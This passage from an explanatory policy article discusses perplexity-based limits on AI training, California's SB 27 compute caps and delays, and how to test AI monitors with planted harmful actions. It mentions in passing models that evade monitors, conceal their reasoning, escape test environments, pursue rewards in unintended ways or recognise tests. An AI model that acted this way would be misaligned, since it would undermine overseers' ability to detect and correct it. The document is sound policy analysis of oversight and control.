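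Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the score by how they set up training or format the evaluation. Under a limit, a developer has an incentive to make its model look less capable than it is, which is easy to do. If the model in the four-token example gave the last token a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/4, that token would contribute 10 bits, raising the average to 3.5 bits and the perplexity to about 11.3. Larsen and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable.

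Auditors would catch that trick by reading the training code, and they could also train the model briefly to see whether its score recovered. A harder case would be a company that switched to training its models to predict several tokens at once. It might have a good technical reason, and the auditors would have to decide whether the old measure still applied. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, and it is certainly harder to game than a developer's own written argument that its model is safe.

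The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways its developer did not intend. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the limit.

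OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan directly. But Pachocki had already named progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his idea, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for developers to coordinate on pacing, but the main dispute is over what to measure.

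### Other measures

Kaplan would track together AI's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures.

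These measures track the danger more directly than perplexity does, but less exactly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR staff, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

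A limit could apply as soon as a model reached either a certain loss or a certain capability score. A developer could then no longer avoid the limit by shifting effort to reinforcement learning. The capability score would have to come from independent testers.

### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A limit on finished models does not stop research into better ways of training them. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused discoveries an overhang. Suppose developers spend a year below a limit and find improvements worth two ordinary generations of models. When the limit rises, they can advance two generations at once, and the evidence about their safeguards will come from models two generations weaker. Someone could also steal the unused methods and apply them without any limit.

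Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. An overhang makes matters worse only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good, and raising a limit gradually would reduce the burst. They also expect developers could amend a first standard as its faults appeared. They would prefer a standard that also restricted algorithmic research, but that restriction would be far harder to enforce because a researcher can work out a better algorithm without a large training run.

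### What SB 27 would do

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. The bill is part of the same wave of legislation as AB 1, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also supports it. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving AI companies.

It mainly targets recursive self-improvement, and most of its measures regulate the inputs to AI research rather than the intelligence of the resulting systems. The provisions below come from Mowshowitz's summary and from Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The last column lists what a regulator would need to know to enforce each one.

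| Provision | Effect | What a regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly public report | Shows how a company divides its computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers | Usage records, independently verified |
| Cap on research computing | Limits the share that goes into building more capable AI | The same records, with agreed categories |
| Minimum spending | Reserves resources for safety and security | What counts as safety work |
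| Delay | Makes a company wait before it uses a new model for AI research | When the model was ready and who used it |
| Speed limit | Restricts how fast capability may rise | Repeated, comparable capability scores |
| Absolute limit | Restricts how capable a model may become | An agreed measure of capability |

The delay is the simplest to enforce. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and must wait two months before using it for AI research. Its researchers would work with the previous model for half of each cycle, and testers would have that time to examine the new one before it was used to help build its successor. Nobody would have to prove that any safeguard was adequate. But the state would have to define what counts as a new model for companies that update theirs continuously.

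The speed limit and the absolute limit would have the same measurement problems as OpenAI's proposal. Mowshowitz writes that both are possible under the bill, and that the government would decide where to move them over time.

### A cap that loosens by itself

California's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News. That is much faster than the yearly advice on definitions under the state's current law, and the cap would need the attention, because a cap on a *share* of computing power loosens whenever the total grows. Suppose the cap is 30% and a company's total computing power doubles in a year. The company may then use twice as much for research without breaking the rule. To hold research computing steady, the office would have to lower the cap in four steps:

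30% → 25.2% → 21.2% → 17.8% → 15%.

If better algorithms also doubled what each unit of computing achieved, the cap would have to fall to 7.5% by the end of the year to keep the effective limit constant. If an office left the cap unchanged for that year, the effective limit would quadruple.

Mowshowitz reports that the well-known OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about caps based on a fraction of computing power. One concern is that the same percentage gives the richest company the most research computing. Another is that a company could raise its research allowance by building more data centres for customers, or describe research as customer service. Independent checks would help prevent such mislabelling. An absolute cap in units of computation would stop the allowance from growing with a company's data centres, but it would most restrict the company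 with the most computing power and would still need adjusting as algorithms improve.

Mowshowitz endorses the bill and says he would not have done so a year earlier, when he would have feared clumsy or overly aggressive implementation. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that the risk of waiting is greater. The strength of this argument depends on that forecast. If it is wrong by several years, California would have time to start with the monthly reports and choose the caps after seeing them.

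The Legislature's session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, so the text may change considerably. The draft federal law that would block state rules on model development could also override it. Some in the industry want governments to act regardless. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, thinks governments must legislate in 2027 on how far AI development can safely go, according to Newsweek.

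### Evidence for moving a limit

A movable limit needs published reasons for changing it, or companies will use each review to lobby. OpenAI names only general reasons, such as better safety methods and the ability to monitor models. The examples below show how a regulator could make such reasons specific under either proposal.

| Subject | Evidence for tightening | Evidence for loosening |
|---|---|---|
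| Monitoring | A model acts where no monitor can see it, or conceals its reasoning | Monitors catch nearly all the misbehaviour that outside testers plant in the newest models |
| Containment | A model escapes from a test environment | Outside testers fail to break out after a stated amount of effort, and companies' logs show no escapes |
| AI research | AI agents make changes faster than staff can check them | Reviewers check a random sample of the changes and find few they had missed |

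Evidence for tightening a capability limit is much easier to get than evidence for loosening it because, as with jailbreaks, a single failure proves that a safeguard can fail, while a quarter without failures doesn't prove that it works. A regulator that required the same standard of proof for both changes would therefore tend to tighten the limit and rarely loosen it. It could correct for this by tightening the limit temporarily after a single incident and making the change permanent only if an investigation found a wider fault.

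### Whether safeguards can be measured well enough

Monitoring is the safeguard OpenAI chose for the first threshold, and it is one of the easier ones to test. Suppose outsiders plant harmful actions among an AI agent's ordinary work and the monitor catches every one. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching 299 in a row would be

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

If the monitor caught all 299 actions in a test, that would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such actions. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 catches without a miss. A company that runs agents all day could carry out that many tests, and an outside body could set the pass mark beforehand.

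But the result covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of. A more capable model may find others, and may also recognise the planted cases as a test. The measurement therefore becomes less reliable as capability rises, even though the limit uses it to decide how far capability may rise. Other safeguards are even harder to test. A pass mark cannot make up for the lack of a reliable science of alignment, which Kaplan writes does not yet exist.

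Davidmanheim would begin by stopping all training until there are agreed rules. Zach Stein-Perlman replies that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. A condition that no developer can meet amounts to a ban. Under commercial pressure, governments or companies might relax the condition on weak evidence and then treat the models as proven safe. Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power directly or delay the use of new models, and SB 27 contains a version of each.

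Supporters can answer that a developer with no good evidence of safety should not be building a more powerful system, so a limit that does not move is working as intended. The delay would also give researchers time to develop better tests, and a shared milestone would give every company a reason to pay for that research. This is a strong argument for holding a limit in place for a year or two, but it weakens the longer the limit lasts, because people would go without the medical and scientific benefits of better models while developers outside the agreement caught up.

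The condition looks workable when each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, because most of what testers learned about the old monitors will still apply and a mistake should be easier to contain. A regulator could therefore require the planted-action test again for each new model. It could not justify a large jump in capability this way, because the evidence would come from a system too different from the new one.
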